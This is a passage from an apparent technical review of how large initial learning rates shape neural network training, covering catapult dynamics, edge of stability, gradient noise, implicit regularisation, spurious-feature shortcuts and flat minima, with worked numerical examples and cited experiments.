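Most modern networks normalise the values inside their layers, so doubling all the weights in such a layer doesn't change its output. The effect of a step therefore depends on its size relative to the length of the weight vector. A step of length 1 turns a vector of length 10 by about 6 degrees, but turns one of length 100 by less than 1 degree. The length changes during training, so the effective learning rate drifts even if the nominal rate is constant. To prevent this, Sadrtdinov and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 whose weights always had the same total length.

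They trained it on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at each of many constant learning rates, and found the three regimes that Kodryan and colleagues had described. At small rates, training converges to a minimum. At medium rates, the loss stops falling above zero and fluctuates there. At the largest rates, the network does no better than guessing. From each starting point, they then either continued training at a small rate or averaged the weights of several later checkpoints.

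| Rate in the first stage | What happens in the first stage | Accuracy after the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Below the convergence threshold | Training converges | No better than using the best small rate from the start |
| Just above the threshold | Loss levels off above zero | Highest of all, whichever small rate follows |
| Further above the threshold | Loss levels off at a higher value | Falls as the first rate rises, and depends on the small rate that follows |
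| Highest rates | Guessing | Sometimes better than a small rate from scratch |

Only initial rates in the narrow band just above the threshold reliably gave the best networks, and Sadrtdinov and colleagues could not reach the same accuracy with any constant small rate. The last row is odd, because a network that only guesses has learned nothing useful. They suggest that the random movement leaves some groups of weights much shorter than others, which raises the effective rate for those groups in the second stage.

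In the experiments, lowering the learning rate gradually through the best range, instead of dropping it in one step, recovered much of the accuracy lost by starting too high. This may be why practitioners can start at quite high rates without finding the threshold first, since most schedules lower the rate in stages.

The best starting learning rates are above the threshold at which the network can no longer finish fitting its training data. Rates further above the threshold fit the data even less well and lead to worse networks, so a worse early fit isn't better in itself. Neither the speed of the early fit nor the size of the early steps has a simple relationship with final accuracy.

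The main results also held in an ordinary ResNet-18 trained with momentum, weight decay and randomly altered images, where the best runs reached about 95% accuracy, matching a standard schedule. The threshold was harder to locate there because small learning rates didn't fully fit the altered images by the end of the run. Sadrtdinov and colleagues placed it roughly where accuracy at the end of the first stage peaked. Even in the controlled setting, the threshold is a small zone that shifts with the length of training. They tested convolutional networks, simple fully connected networks and vision transformers on image or artificial data, and they don't claim that the band exists everywhere.

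Their results also cast some doubt on the learning-order account. They split test images into frequency bands, from the constant background colour through broad shapes to fine detail, and measured accuracy on images that kept only one band. Networks that started at small rates used the bands about equally, with a slight preference for background colour and broad shapes. Networks that started in the best range of rates relied mostly on middle frequencies, which earlier work had linked to good generalisation. On Li and colleagues' account, a large-rate network first learns whatever is easiest to fit. Sadrtdinov and colleagues suggest instead that it may favour more complex features if they predict the label better. I would not call this a refutation, because a frequency band is only a stand-in for a feature and middle frequencies aren't necessarily hard to fit in the sense of the theorem.

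A small sweep from June 2026 shows how far accuracy can fall when the starting rate is too high. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs and a fully connected network on MNIST for 20, both with batches of 128:

| Learning rate | Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy on MNIST |
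|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.717 | 0.968 |
| 0.01 | 0.807 | 0.981 |
| 0.05 | 0.748 | 0.985 |
| 0.1 | 0.609 | 0.977 |

On CIFAR-10, raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the score by almost 20 percentage points. Each figure comes from a single random seed, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop of that size, since three seeds at 0.01 in the same study averaged 0.803 with a standard deviation of 0.005. A more serious caveat is that the CIFAR-10 network failed to converge properly at 0.1. The low score therefore reflects unstable training and doesn't show how well a network generalises after a large rate and a proper annealing phase. The best rate was also five times higher on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, so whether a rate is large depends on the network and task.

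### Gradient noise or long steps

The gradient-flow formulas showed that a larger learning rate can change where training ends up only through mini-batch noise or through steps too long to follow the smooth path. These two effects are hard to separate because lowering η shrinks both the step and its random part.

In Li and colleagues' theorem, the benefit comes from noise, and they found some direct evidence for this. In the first experiment, on CIFAR-10 without patches, they added noise inside the small-rate network and gradually reduced it during training. Accuracy rose from 84.93% to 89.65%, closing most of the gap to the large-rate network's 90.41%. They ran this only once, and the noise they added is a different kind from the noise in mini-batch gradients.

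Mohtashami, Jaggi and Stich (2023), in *Special Properties of Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates*, tried to restore the mini-batch noise itself at a small learning rate. They cut the rate from 0.01 to 0.001 but took ten steps in a row on each mini-batch, which moves the weights about as far in that batch's direction as one long step would. They trained a ResNet-18 without normalisation layers on CIFAR-10, using the same starting weights and batch order as the run at 0.01. They also trained at 0.001 with one step per batch for 2,000 epochs instead of 200, to match the number of steps in the run with repeated batches.

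Averaged over three runs, the network trained with repeated batches did better than the ordinary network trained at a small learning rate but worse than the one trained at 0.01. Mohtashami and colleagues concluded that noise accounts for part of the benefit and that step length has a separate effect.

But the repeated batches don't restore the noise exactly. In the cat-and-dog example from the start, one step at η = 0.2 on the dog alone moves w from −0.5 to 0.3. Ten steps at 0.02 on the dog move it only to 0.07, because the gradient shrinks as the network fits the dog. At η = 0.6, one step takes w to 1.9, far past the dog's own minimum at 0.5, while ten steps at 0.06 take it to 0.44 without overshooting. The remaining gap in accuracy could therefore come partly from overshooting, an effect of long steps, and partly from somewhat less noise than in the run at 0.01.

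Mohtashami and colleagues also tested training without noise. They first brought a network close to a minimum by training it at the small rate for 20 epochs with repeated batches. They then used the full dataset at every step, with a learning rate of either 0.001 or 0.01. At 0.001 the network stayed on its course. At 0.01 the loss rose sharply and then fell, and the weights moved in a different direction, which they kept to even after the rate dropped back to 0.001. This resembles the catapult effect that theorists had described in simpler models. It shows that large steps alone can move a network to a different region, but they left open whether that region generalises better.

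They proved that this can happen with a simple kind of loss, which has a sharp local minimum surrounded by a wide bowl that leads to the global minimum. Suppose the curvature is 50 inside the sharp well and 2 in the bowl. With a learning rate of η = 0.01, each step inside the well halves the distance to its bottom, so the weight settles there. With η = 0.1, each step multiplies that distance by −4, so a weight that starts 0.01 from the bottom is 0.04 away after one step, 0.16 after two and 0.64 after three. Once the weight has left the well, each step in the bowl reduces its distance to the global minimum by 20%. For suitable curvatures and distances, training with the large rate reaches the global minimum from almost every starting point, while training with the small rate can get stuck in the sharp minimum.

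Noise can't always replace long steps in this kind of landscape. Mohtashami and colleagues constructed a loss with a wide local minimum, which a run with a small learning rate can escape only if the noise is strong. But noise that strong would also keep pushing the run out of the region around the global minimum. Their argument uses uniform random noise, which is simpler than the noise from real mini-batches.

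Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, approached the dispute from the other side, by asking whether a network can do without mini-batch noise altogether. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 images in every step and changed the training procedure until it matched SGD:

| Training | Updates | Highest learning rate | Validation accuracy |
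|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with batches of 128 | 117,000 | 0.1 | 95.70% |
| Full batch with the same settings | 300 | 0.1 | 75.42% |
| Full batch for 3,000 epochs | 3,000 | 0.4 | 87.36% |
| The same with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 0.4 | 93.85% |
| Clipping and a gradient penalty | 3,000 | 0.4 | 94.97% |
| Clipping, penalty and doubled rate | 3,000 | 0.8 | 95.68% |

Gradient clipping shortens any step whose gradient is longer than a set limit. This makes full-batch training more stable but doesn't completely remove the sudden spikes in the loss. With clipping and longer training, full-batch training reached about the same training loss as SGD. About 18 points of the original 20-point gap therefore came from poor optimisation, and only the remaining two are a difference in generalisation between networks that fit the training data equally well.

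The gradient penalty closed most of the remaining gap. It comes from theoretical work on the effect of finite step sizes. To a good approximation, full-batch gradient descent at learning rate η follows the smooth path of a slightly different loss, which is the original loss plus η/4 times the squared length of the gradient. With mini-batches, the extra term instead uses the average squared length of the individual batch gradients. In the cat-and-dog example at w = 0.6, the two examples' gradients cancel, so a penalty on the full gradient would be zero, but a penalty on each example's gradient would not.

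Geiping and colleagues added the mini-batch version of the penalty explicitly, using fixed groups of images, and groups of 32 gave the best results. Adding the same penalty to ordinary SGD barely changed its accuracy, at 95.81%, which suggests that SGD already has most of the effect built in. Adding simple random noise to the full gradient instead gave only 61% to 79% accuracy, depending on the type of noise.

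Without the penalty, raising the learning rate from 0.4 to 0.8 changed accuracy from 93.85% to 93.75%, so longer steps alone did not help. With the penalty, the same increase added 0.7 points. But Geiping and colleagues made the penalty's strength proportional to the learning rate, so doubling the rate also doubled the penalty's strength, and the gain could come from either change.

These runs were still partly random because the altered images were chosen at random. To remove this randomness, the researchers made ten altered copies of every image in advance and trained on all of them at every step. Accuracy was 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same images. Without any altered images, the full-batch method reached 89.17%, well above SGD at its default settings (84.32%) but slightly below SGD with newly tuned settings (90.07%).

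So random mini-batches aren't necessary for good generalisation, at least on CIFAR-10 with these networks. This is compatible with Mohtashami and colleagues' result that noise isn't sufficient. The penalty can't be attributed to noise or long steps alone, since its strength depends on the step size and its form depends on how the data are divided into batches. It also can't be the full explanation. It is zero at a minimum where every batch's gradient is zero, so it can't push a network out of a sharp well as a long step can. Geiping and colleagues used learning rates four to eight times as high as the rate for SGD, so their result doesn't show that long steps are unnecessary.

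### Large rates and shortcuts

In the patch experiment, a small learning rate made a network depend on a shortcut. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied this effect systematically in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. In one of their datasets, Colored MNIST, each digit usually has its own colour, so a network can get 97.5% of the training images right from colour alone, but the colour is misleading in the other 2.5%. In the test set, the colour carries no information about the digit, so a network has to use the shape.

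They trained networks at a constant rate until they fitted every training image and repeated this for a range of rates. In each case, they stopped raising the rate when training diverged or test accuracy collapsed. The lowest and highest test accuracies in some of these sweeps were:

| Network | Dataset | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Colored MNIST | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Colored MNIST | 55.7% | 86.4% |
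| ResNet-50 | Double MNIST | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| ResNet-18 | MNIST-CIFAR | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| Fully connected | Colored MNIST | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Fully connected | MNIST-CIFAR | 35.2% | 35.4% |

Double MNIST pairs the digit that matters with a brighter one as the shortcut, and MNIST-CIFAR pairs a CIFAR-10 picture with a handwritten digit. Higher learning rates generally gave higher accuracy. All of these networks fitted their training data perfectly, so training accuracy couldn't distinguish a ResNet-50 that scored 42% from one that scored 96%. The benefit of higher rates was much smaller in fully connected networks. On MNIST-CIFAR it was practically absent, although Barsbey and colleagues tried only a tenfold range of rates there, compared with 250-fold for the ResNet-18.

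They argue that a network learns the simple shortcut first at any learning rate, so their explanation does not depend on learning order. A large rate then makes the network's outputs grow quickly, so it becomes very confident, including on the few images where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. These confident mistakes come to dominate the gradient and force the network to find another feature.

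Suppose there are two classes, and the colour misleads in one image out of 40. If the network's raw output for the class that the colour suggests is 2 higher than for the other class, each of the 39 ordinary images pushes the network towards relying on colour with strength 0.12, and the misleading image pushes it away with strength 0.88. The ordinary images push with a total strength of 4.6, so the network keeps relying on colour. If the outputs are three times as large, the ordinary images push with a total strength of only 0.1 and the misleading one with 1.0, so the net push is away from colour. Barsbey and colleagues argue that this pressure is missing with a small learning rate, and that the network can then memorise the misleading images one by one while keeping the shortcut.

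As evidence, they report that test accuracy correlated strongly with the largest share of a mini-batch's loss that came from misleading images during training. That fits the explanation, but the learning rate could affect both separately. A stronger test would be to raise the weight of the misleading images directly at a small learning rate and see whether the whole benefit appears.

The learning-order account would not have predicted these results. In Li and colleagues' theorem, a large learning rate favours patterns that are easy to fit, and the patch was a shortcut that is hard to fit. Colour is an easy shortcut, so by this account a network trained with a large rate should rely on it at least as much as one trained with a small rate. If both experiments are right, large rates can protect against both kinds of shortcut, perhaps for different reasons.

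Varying momentum or batch size gave similar gains to varying the learning rate. For a ResNet-18 on Colored MNIST, the best accuracy was 92.2% from varying the learning rate, 91.2% from varying momentum and 90.3% from varying batch size. Momentum changes the effective learning rate and smaller batches add noise, so these results don't show whether noise or step length matters more. Combining a high learning rate with a penalty on large weights raised the best accuracy to 94.3%.

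Barsbey and colleagues think the same process helps on ordinary datasets, which may contain shortcuts that nobody has noticed. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they picked out test images that most large-rate networks got right and most small-rate networks got wrong, and estimated which pixels each network relied on. The small-rate networks relied more on backgrounds, colours and textures, and the large-rate ones on the outlines of objects. Because they selected images on which the two groups disagree, this comparison doesn't show how much of the overall difference in accuracy comes from shortcuts. They got a similar result when they measured reliance on backgrounds across whole datasets, but those measurements depend on the methods for tracing predictions back to pixels.

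To test when the large rate has its effect, they also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 starting at a rate of 0.1 and lowered it to 0.001 by a chosen step. Lowering it by step 1,000, which is two epochs with batches of 100 images, gave almost the full benefit of training at 0.1 throughout. The early phase can therefore be decisive even when a network still has nearly all of its fitting left to do. If Barsbey and colleagues are right about the mechanism, a strong pull toward the correct labels does help in those two epochs, but it comes mainly from the few images on which the network is confidently wrong.

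## What large steps do to the solution that training finds

A large learning rate η can take a network off the gradient-flow path and toward a different solution. Researchers have proposed several ways this could improve generalisation, most of which start from the instability that sets in when η exceeds its ceiling.

### The stability limit

The cat-and-dog example had a ceiling on η of 2 divided by the curvature. The same limit holds for any loss shaped like a bowl, ½a(w − w\*)², where a is the curvature and w\* is the best value of a single weight w. The gradient is a(w − w\*), so one step of gradient descent gives

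new w − w\* = (1 − ηa)(w − w\*)

The distance to the minimum shrinks only if 1 − ηa lies between −1 and 1, so η has to be below 2/a.

A quadratic loss with many weights splits into one such bowl for each eigenvector of its matrix of second derivatives. Cohen and colleagues give an example with curvatures of 20 and 1. At η = 0.09, ten steps reduce the distance to 11% of its starting value in the steep direction and 39% in the shallow one. At η = 0.11, the distance in the shallow direction falls slightly further, to 31%, but the distance in the steep direction grows sixfold.

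Training at learning rate η can settle only where the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss, is below 2/η. A rate of 0.01 allows a sharpness of up to 200, and a rate of 0.1 only up to 20. A large rate therefore rules out some solutions that a small rate could reach.

### The catapult

On a truly quadratic loss, training above the limit diverges, but a network's curvature changes as its weights move, so training can sometimes recover. *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) works out how this happens in a linear network with one hidden layer of n units, trained on one example with input 1 and label 0.

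A model with just two weights, a and b, and output f = ab/√n obeys the same equations. Its loss is f²/2, and λ = (a² + b²)/n measures the curvature. One step of gradient descent gives exactly

new f = f(1 − ηλ + η²f²/n)

new λ = λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4)

While f is small, the first equation is nearly the same as the one for the bowl, so the error grows if ηλ is above 2. In the second equation, every step lowers the curvature if ηλ is below 4, and a larger error lowers it more. So when ηλ is between 2 and 4, the growing error can bring the curvature back under the limit.

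Here is a run with η = 1, n = 100, λ = 3 and f = 1, which corresponds to starting weights of about 17.3 and 0.58:

| Step | Output f | Loss | Curvature λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| 1 | −1.99 | 1.98 | 2.99 |
| 2 | 3.88 | 7.53 | 2.95 |
| 3 | −6.98 | 24.4 | 2.79 |
| 4 | 9.11 | 41.5 | 2.20 |
| 5 | −3.40 | 5.77 | 0.71 |
| 6 | −1.37 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| 7 | −0.94 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| 8 | −0.70 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
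| 9 | −0.55 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 10 | −0.43 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

For four steps the prediction moves away from the label and the loss grows about eightyfold. The large output then cuts the curvature to 0.71, well under the limit of 2, and the error starts to shrink. Training ends with λ at about 0.18.

With η = 0.1, the output shrinks by 30% at every step and reaches 0.03 after ten, but λ stays at 2.99. This small rate fits the label much faster than the large one, but its solution is more than 16 times as sharp. If early pull means how far the first steps move predictions toward the labels, the large rate has a negative early pull here, so any benefit has to come from the solution it reaches.

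If ηλ starts above 4, the curvature rises along with the error and training diverges. In networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, Lewkowycz and colleagues found that the upper limit on η is closer to 12/λ than 4/λ. In a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the loss rose and fell in fewer than ten steps, so recording it once per epoch would miss the change.

They also tested whether the catapult improves accuracy, using squared loss and SGD without momentum. When every run had the same number of steps, the best test accuracy always came from a learning rate above 2/λ. This comparison favours large rates, because runs with small rates make less progress in the same number of steps. They therefore also compared runs with the same product of learning rate and number of steps, and then lowered every rate to the same final value. The wide ResNet still did best above 2/λ. A smaller convolutional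 network did equally well at every rate up to the point of divergence, so the flatter solutions that the catapult produced in that network were no more accurate.

### The edge of stability

A catapult happens only if the curvature is above 2/η at the start, but a network that starts below that limit usually reaches it later. When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG network, a deep convolutional classifier, on CIFAR-10 with a close approximation to gradient flow, the curvature rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay under the limit throughout, gradient descent would need a learning rate below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, for which the limit is 12.5, it finished training in 329 steps.

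At the edge of stability, the weights oscillate along the sharpest direction, and the oscillation grows until it lowers the sharpness, much as the growing error does in the catapult model. The sharpness then starts to climb again. Cohen and colleagues suggest viewing this as an endless series of tiny catapults. *The Road Taken* (2026) finds the same state with other optimisers, including Adam, but also finds that the sharpness settles at levels that deviate systematically from the standard formulas.

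Lowering the learning rate during training raises the limit on sharpness. When Cohen and colleagues cut the rate from 2/200 to 2/300, the sharpness immediately rose from about 200 and stopped at about 300. This is evidence against the idea that a large initial rate helps by leaving the network in a flat region, because some of that flatness disappears once the rate drops. The idea could still be right if the early phase leads to a region where even the sharper solutions generalise well.

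Large steps don't affect all training examples equally. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) trained a fully connected network on 10,000 images of automobiles and trucks, using the whole dataset at every step. They tracked four groups of 50 images: typical images, images near the boundary between the classes, images distorted far beyond the normal range, and typical images with flipped labels. When the sharpness first reached 2/η, they split the run in two and halved the learning rate η in one branch, which temporarily moved that branch away from the edge of stability.

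At equal η times steps, the branch that stayed at the edge had fitted the distorted and mislabelled images better, and the typical and boundary images worse. Kwag and colleagues found that a group is fitted better at the edge if its gradient lines up with the sharpest direction and doesn't fade during training. With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, gradients fade once the network is confidently right, and only the mislabelled images were fitted better.

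In this experiment, large steps strengthened the pull toward wrong labels and weakened the influence of typical, correctly labelled images. That fits Barsbey and colleagues' account of shortcuts. Giving more influence to images on which the network is confidently wrong helps if they expose a shortcut and does harm if their labels are wrong. The trade-off weakened with more classes, and the study covers only full-batch training. Its generalisation tests used a single random seed, and generalisation improved in some and worsened in others, depending on which group of images dominated the sharpest direction.

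### Faster training after an unstable start

A large rate can also make training faster overall, even though the loss rises at first. Emmanouilidis, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SGD with Large Learning Rates*, proved this for SGD with the cross-entropy loss on separable data, which a linear classifier can label without errors. With a small fixed rate, the training loss after T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/T. With a rate proportional to the planned number of steps, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/T². Doubling the length of training, and the rate with it, then divides the loss by four instead of two.

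A learning rate η that causes large spikes at the start becomes stable later because the curvature of this loss falls along with the loss. For a linear model whose inputs have length at most 1, the sharpness is at most twice the loss, so it is below the stability threshold of 2/η once the loss is below 1/η. From then on, the large steps make fast progress. Mini-batch noise could make training unstable again, but Emmanouilidis and colleagues show that, with high probability, it doesn't once the loss is low enough. The same result holds for certain two-layer networks. In experiments with a linear model and a small network on fixed CIFAR-10 features, the loss spiked early, then fell steadily, and the final values followed the 1/T² curve.

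The theorem is about training loss, so it doesn't show that large rates improve generalisation. Data can also be separable when the labels are wrong. If a model can fit a set of wrong labels, the theorem predicts that a large rate will speed up that fit too.

### A penalty on steep paths

The gradient penalty that Geiping and colleagues used comes from a subtler effect of long steps, below the stability limit. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, derived it by comparing one step with the smooth path. Let g be the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives. A step of gradient descent moves the weights by −ηg. Gradient flow over the same time η moves them by −ηg + ½η²Hg, ignoring smaller terms, because the gradient changes along the way. The two differ by ½η²Hg. Since 2Hg is the gradient of the squared length of g, gradient descent stays closer to the smooth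 path of a modified loss:

L + (η/4) × |g|²

In the cat-and-dog example at η = 0.2, one step leaves 50% of the distance to the minimum. Flow on the modified loss leaves 53.5%, much closer to this than the 60.7% left by gradient flow. At η = 0.6, the step overshoots the minimum and lands on the other side at 50% of the original distance, but flow on the modified loss stays on the same side with 7% left. A smooth path can't jump across a minimum, so the formula doesn't capture what happens at the edge of stability. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) shows this in a small five-layer network, where the modified flow predicted a falling loss while the actual loss rose.

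The penalty can change which of many equally good minima a run reaches, although it can't push the run out of a bad one. In the two-weight model, gradient flow never changes a² − b², but each step of gradient descent multiplies it by 1 − η²f²/n. This makes the two weights more equal in size and leads to a flatter solution. The effect of one step grows with η², but a run with a larger learning rate needs fewer steps, so the total effect is roughly proportional to η.

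Barrett and Dherin trained fully connected networks on MNIST with widths from 50 to 1,600 units and learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.5. Networks trained with larger rates reached higher test accuracy and had smaller gradients at the point where that accuracy peaked. Larger rates could have improved accuracy by some means other than smaller gradients, so Barrett and Dherin also added the gradient penalty explicitly to the loss of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which raised test accuracy by more than 12 points. They describe this as an initial demonstration. The gain was much smaller in the better-tuned runs of Geiping and colleagues, so its size seems to depend heavily on the rest of the training procedure.

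### Sparse features

A penalty that vanishes at a minimum has little time to affect the solution if training converges quickly. Large steps can keep the penalty active by holding the loss above zero. Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) found in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* that SGD with commonly used large steps can jump from one side of a valley in the loss to the other, so that the loss stops falling. Meanwhile, a slower random drift moves the network toward sparse solutions, which rely on few features. The features became sparser the longer the steps stayed large.

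A network with output a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂ + … shows why persistent noise can do this. Near a perfect fit, noise in the labels turns the penalty into one on the squared gradient of the network's output. If all inputs have variance 1, this is proportional to the sum of a² + b² over the inputs. For an input whose effect ab has size p, the smallest possible a² + b² is 2p, reached when a and b are equal in size. One effect of size 1 therefore adds at least 2 to the sum, while ten effects of size 0.2 add at least 4. If both solutions fit the training data, the noise favours the single effect, whereas a penalty on the squares of the effects would favour the ten.

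The blog post *Implicit bias by large learning rate* demonstrates the preference on a small task. The inputs have 30 dimensions, and the target is the square of the first. A network with 100 hidden units was trained on 200 examples until its training loss was almost zero. Every learning rate up to 0.03 gave a test error of 0.40. Larger rates gave lower error, but the network solved the task only at rates just below 0.096, the point at which training starts to diverge. Each step used all the training data, so there was no mini-batch noise.

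Two other changes reduced the error without a very large learning rate. Adding random noise to the labels at each step brought the error down to 0.01 at a rate of 0.03, but took 100,000 steps instead of about 1,000. Dividing the network's output by 100 brought the error to 0.00 at a rate of 0.01, which fits the advantage of small starting weights in the diagonal networks described earlier. According to the post, the benefit of a large rate is fragile and depends on the number of hidden units and the scale of the starting weights. A preference for sparse solutions helps only when few features matter.

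### A large rate and an early stop in one example

None of these mechanisms is necessary for a large initial rate to help. Nakkiran (2020), in *Learning Rate Annealing Can Provably Help Generalization, Even for Convex Problems*, gives an example with two weights, a single minimum, no label noise and no mini-batches. Each example involves only one of the weights, and new examples are equally likely to involve either. The training set has three examples. With probability 3/4, two of them involve one weight and the third involves the other. If d₁ and d₂ are the errors in the two weights, then

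training loss = ⅔d₁² + ⅓d₂²

test loss = ½d₁² + ½d₂²

Both losses are zero at the same point, but their shapes differ. If training stops when the training loss reaches a small value ε, the test loss is 0.75ε when all the remaining error is in the first weight and 1.5ε when it is all in the second.

A small rate corrects the first weight twice as fast, because its curvature is twice as large, so most of the remaining error ends up in the second. A rate of 1.5 is exactly at the stability limit for the first weight, whose error flips sign at each step without shrinking. The same rate removes the error in the second weight in a single step. Annealing then lets the first weight converge. If both errors start at 10 and training stops at a loss of 0.01, the results are:

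| Training | Error in weight 1 | Error in weight 2 | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small rate throughout | 0.003 | 0.173 | 0.010 | 0.0150 |
| Large rate, then small | −0.122 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.0075 |

The large learning rate halves the test loss, even though it fits the training data more slowly at first. After ten steps, the training loss is 66.7 at a rate of 1.5 and 4.8 at a rate of 0.15. The crossing accuracy curves of Li and colleagues show the same pattern, but this problem is simple enough to solve by hand.

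The large rate's advantage in this example depends on early stopping, because without it both runs reach the single minimum and have a test loss of zero. It also depends on a mismatch between the training and test losses that favours the large rate. If 90% of new examples involved the first weight, the test loss would be 0.003 with the small rate and 0.0135 with the large rate. Label noise could also reverse the result. In the earlier kernel example, the noise lay in the low-curvature direction, so a rate that learns this direction first would fit the noise before the pattern.

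Nakkiran notes that real networks share some of these features, since training usually stops at a small positive loss and the training set is small relative to the number of weights. But the example has only one basin, and much of the evidence on real networks suggests that the initial learning rate affects which basin training ends up in.

### Do flat solutions generalise better?

The catapult, the edge of stability and the gradient penalty all lead to flatter solutions, but this explains better generalisation only if flatness itself helps. Ahmed and colleagues trace the idea that it does to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1997, and note later evidence that large batches lead SGD to sharper solutions than small ones do. The intuition is that the test loss has its minimum at slightly different weights from the training loss. If the two minima are 0.1 apart, a weight at the training minimum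 has an extra test loss of 0.01 where the curvature is 2, and 0.25 where it is 50.

Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that one can change a network's sharpness without changing its predictions. For example, a network with output abx makes the same predictions with a = b = 1 as with a = 10 and b = 0.1, so it generalises equally well with either pair of weights. With the squared loss on an input of 1, its sharpness is a² + b², which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer by a positive constant and dividing the next by it also changes the sharpness but not the predictions. So sharpness alone can't determine how well a network generalises.

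One reply is to use a measure of flatness that such rescaling doesn't change. In the example, multiplying the curvature along a, which is b², by a² gives 1 for both networks. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, describe two such measures, the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness, and note that studies using them again found a link between flatness and generalisation.

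Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, reply instead that ordinary curvature still governs the path SGD takes. Suppose the loss has a valley with a level floor but walls that are steeper in some places than others. Noise keeps pushing the weights up the walls, where the downhill direction also points partly along the valley, toward the part with gentler walls. The average push along the valley is stronger with a larger learning rate and a smaller batch.

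They tested this with wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 by finding low-loss paths between pairs of trained networks. The curvature was higher in the middle of these paths than at the ends. When they started SGD from a point inside a path and kept it on the path, it drifted back to the flatter end, even where the loss rose. Larger learning rates and smaller batches made the drift faster. This is good evidence that noisy training tends to move towards flat regions, but it doesn't show that those regions generalise better. In the abx example, the same tendency would move a network from a = 10 to a = 1 without changing its predictions.

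Mason-Williams and colleagues tested the link between flatness and generalisation using sharpness measures that rescaling doesn't affect. They trained ResNets, VGGs and vision transformers on CIFAR and TinyImageNet, with and without weight decay, data augmentation and sharpness-aware minimisation, a method designed to find flat solutions. Networks trained with these additions often ended up sharper but generalised better. Among ResNets and VGGs trained without them, flatter networks had smaller generalisation gaps. A correlation within one training recipe can therefore vanish or reverse across recipes. They argue that a function with a tighter boundary between classes needs more precise weights, so a sharp solution may reflect a more complex function rather than memorisation.

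The flattest solutions can be useless. *Flatland* (Galli, Fox and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that looks for the largest step at which training still converges, and tested it with the squared loss on 5,000 images at a time. In several runs the sharpness fell to exactly 2/K, where K is the number of classes. Sharpness can't go lower if the network's last layer has biases (constants added to each output), because the curvature along each bias is always 2/K. The runs that reached this value within about 100 steps got stuck there, and their networks did no better than guessing. The gradients of the hidden layers had almost vanished, so little except the biases could still change.

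Runs that stayed slightly above the floor often reached a low training loss and high test accuracy. The stability limit equals 2/K when η = K, so Galli and colleagues capped the step size below K, which turned failed runs into successful ones. The failures clearly show that large early steps can do harm, but they are weaker evidence about flatness among well-trained networks, because the stuck networks never fitted their training data.

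## Experiments that change the strength or timing of early learning

The most direct way to test the hypothesis is to change early training while keeping the architecture and the final training set the same. Some researchers have changed how strongly a network learns features, and others have changed the data or the training settings for only part of a run.

### Rescaling the output

To vary the strength of feature learning, Yeom and colleagues change the output multiplier c described earlier and set the learning rate to η/c. Dividing by c cancels the multiplier's effect on the gradient, so if the outputs start near zero, the first steps move the weights equally far for any c but move the predictions in proportion to c. At c = 1/16, the first step changes the predictions a sixteenth as much as at c = 1. A small c thus gives strong feature learning but a weak early pull, if early pull means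 how fast the predictions move.

They trained a VGG19 and ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. For each network they tried a grid of values for c and η, with three random seeds per setting. They left out any setting in which a run failed to pass 99% training accuracy, so all the networks they compared had fitted their training data.

Yeom and colleagues found that lowering c below its default of 1, which strengthens feature learning, raised test accuracy up to a point and then reduced it. In one network on CIFAR-100, with the learning rate tuned for each value of c, the best setting averaged 59.76% at c = 1/16 and 53.57% at c = 1.

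The choice of c mattered more on harder tasks. Yeom and colleagues used BigGAN, an image generator, to make pictures of ten dog breeds, and controlled how much the pictures could vary by setting part of the generator's random input to zero. The more variation they allowed, the more accuracy a ResNet-18 lost with a poorly chosen c.

These figures are the highest test accuracy at any point in 80 epochs, which slightly overstates the accuracy of every setting. The same c was also best when they stopped a ResNet-18 at its lowest validation loss on the dog pictures. A bigger limitation is that the training recipe had no momentum, weight decay, altered images or falling learning rate. 60% is low for CIFAR-100, where *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion* reports 74.41% for a DenseNet, another convolutional classifier, trained with altered images and a tuned learning rate. The six-point gain could be smaller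 with the usual techniques.

### Early alignment

Yeom and colleagues explain the peak with a two-layer ReLU network that starts from small weights, which has the same effect as a small c. While the output is close to zero, the network is about equally wrong on every example, so the push on each hidden unit is roughly the sum of the inputs that activate it, each with a sign that depends on its label. This push turns the unit's weights toward a direction set by the data well before they are large enough to affect the output.

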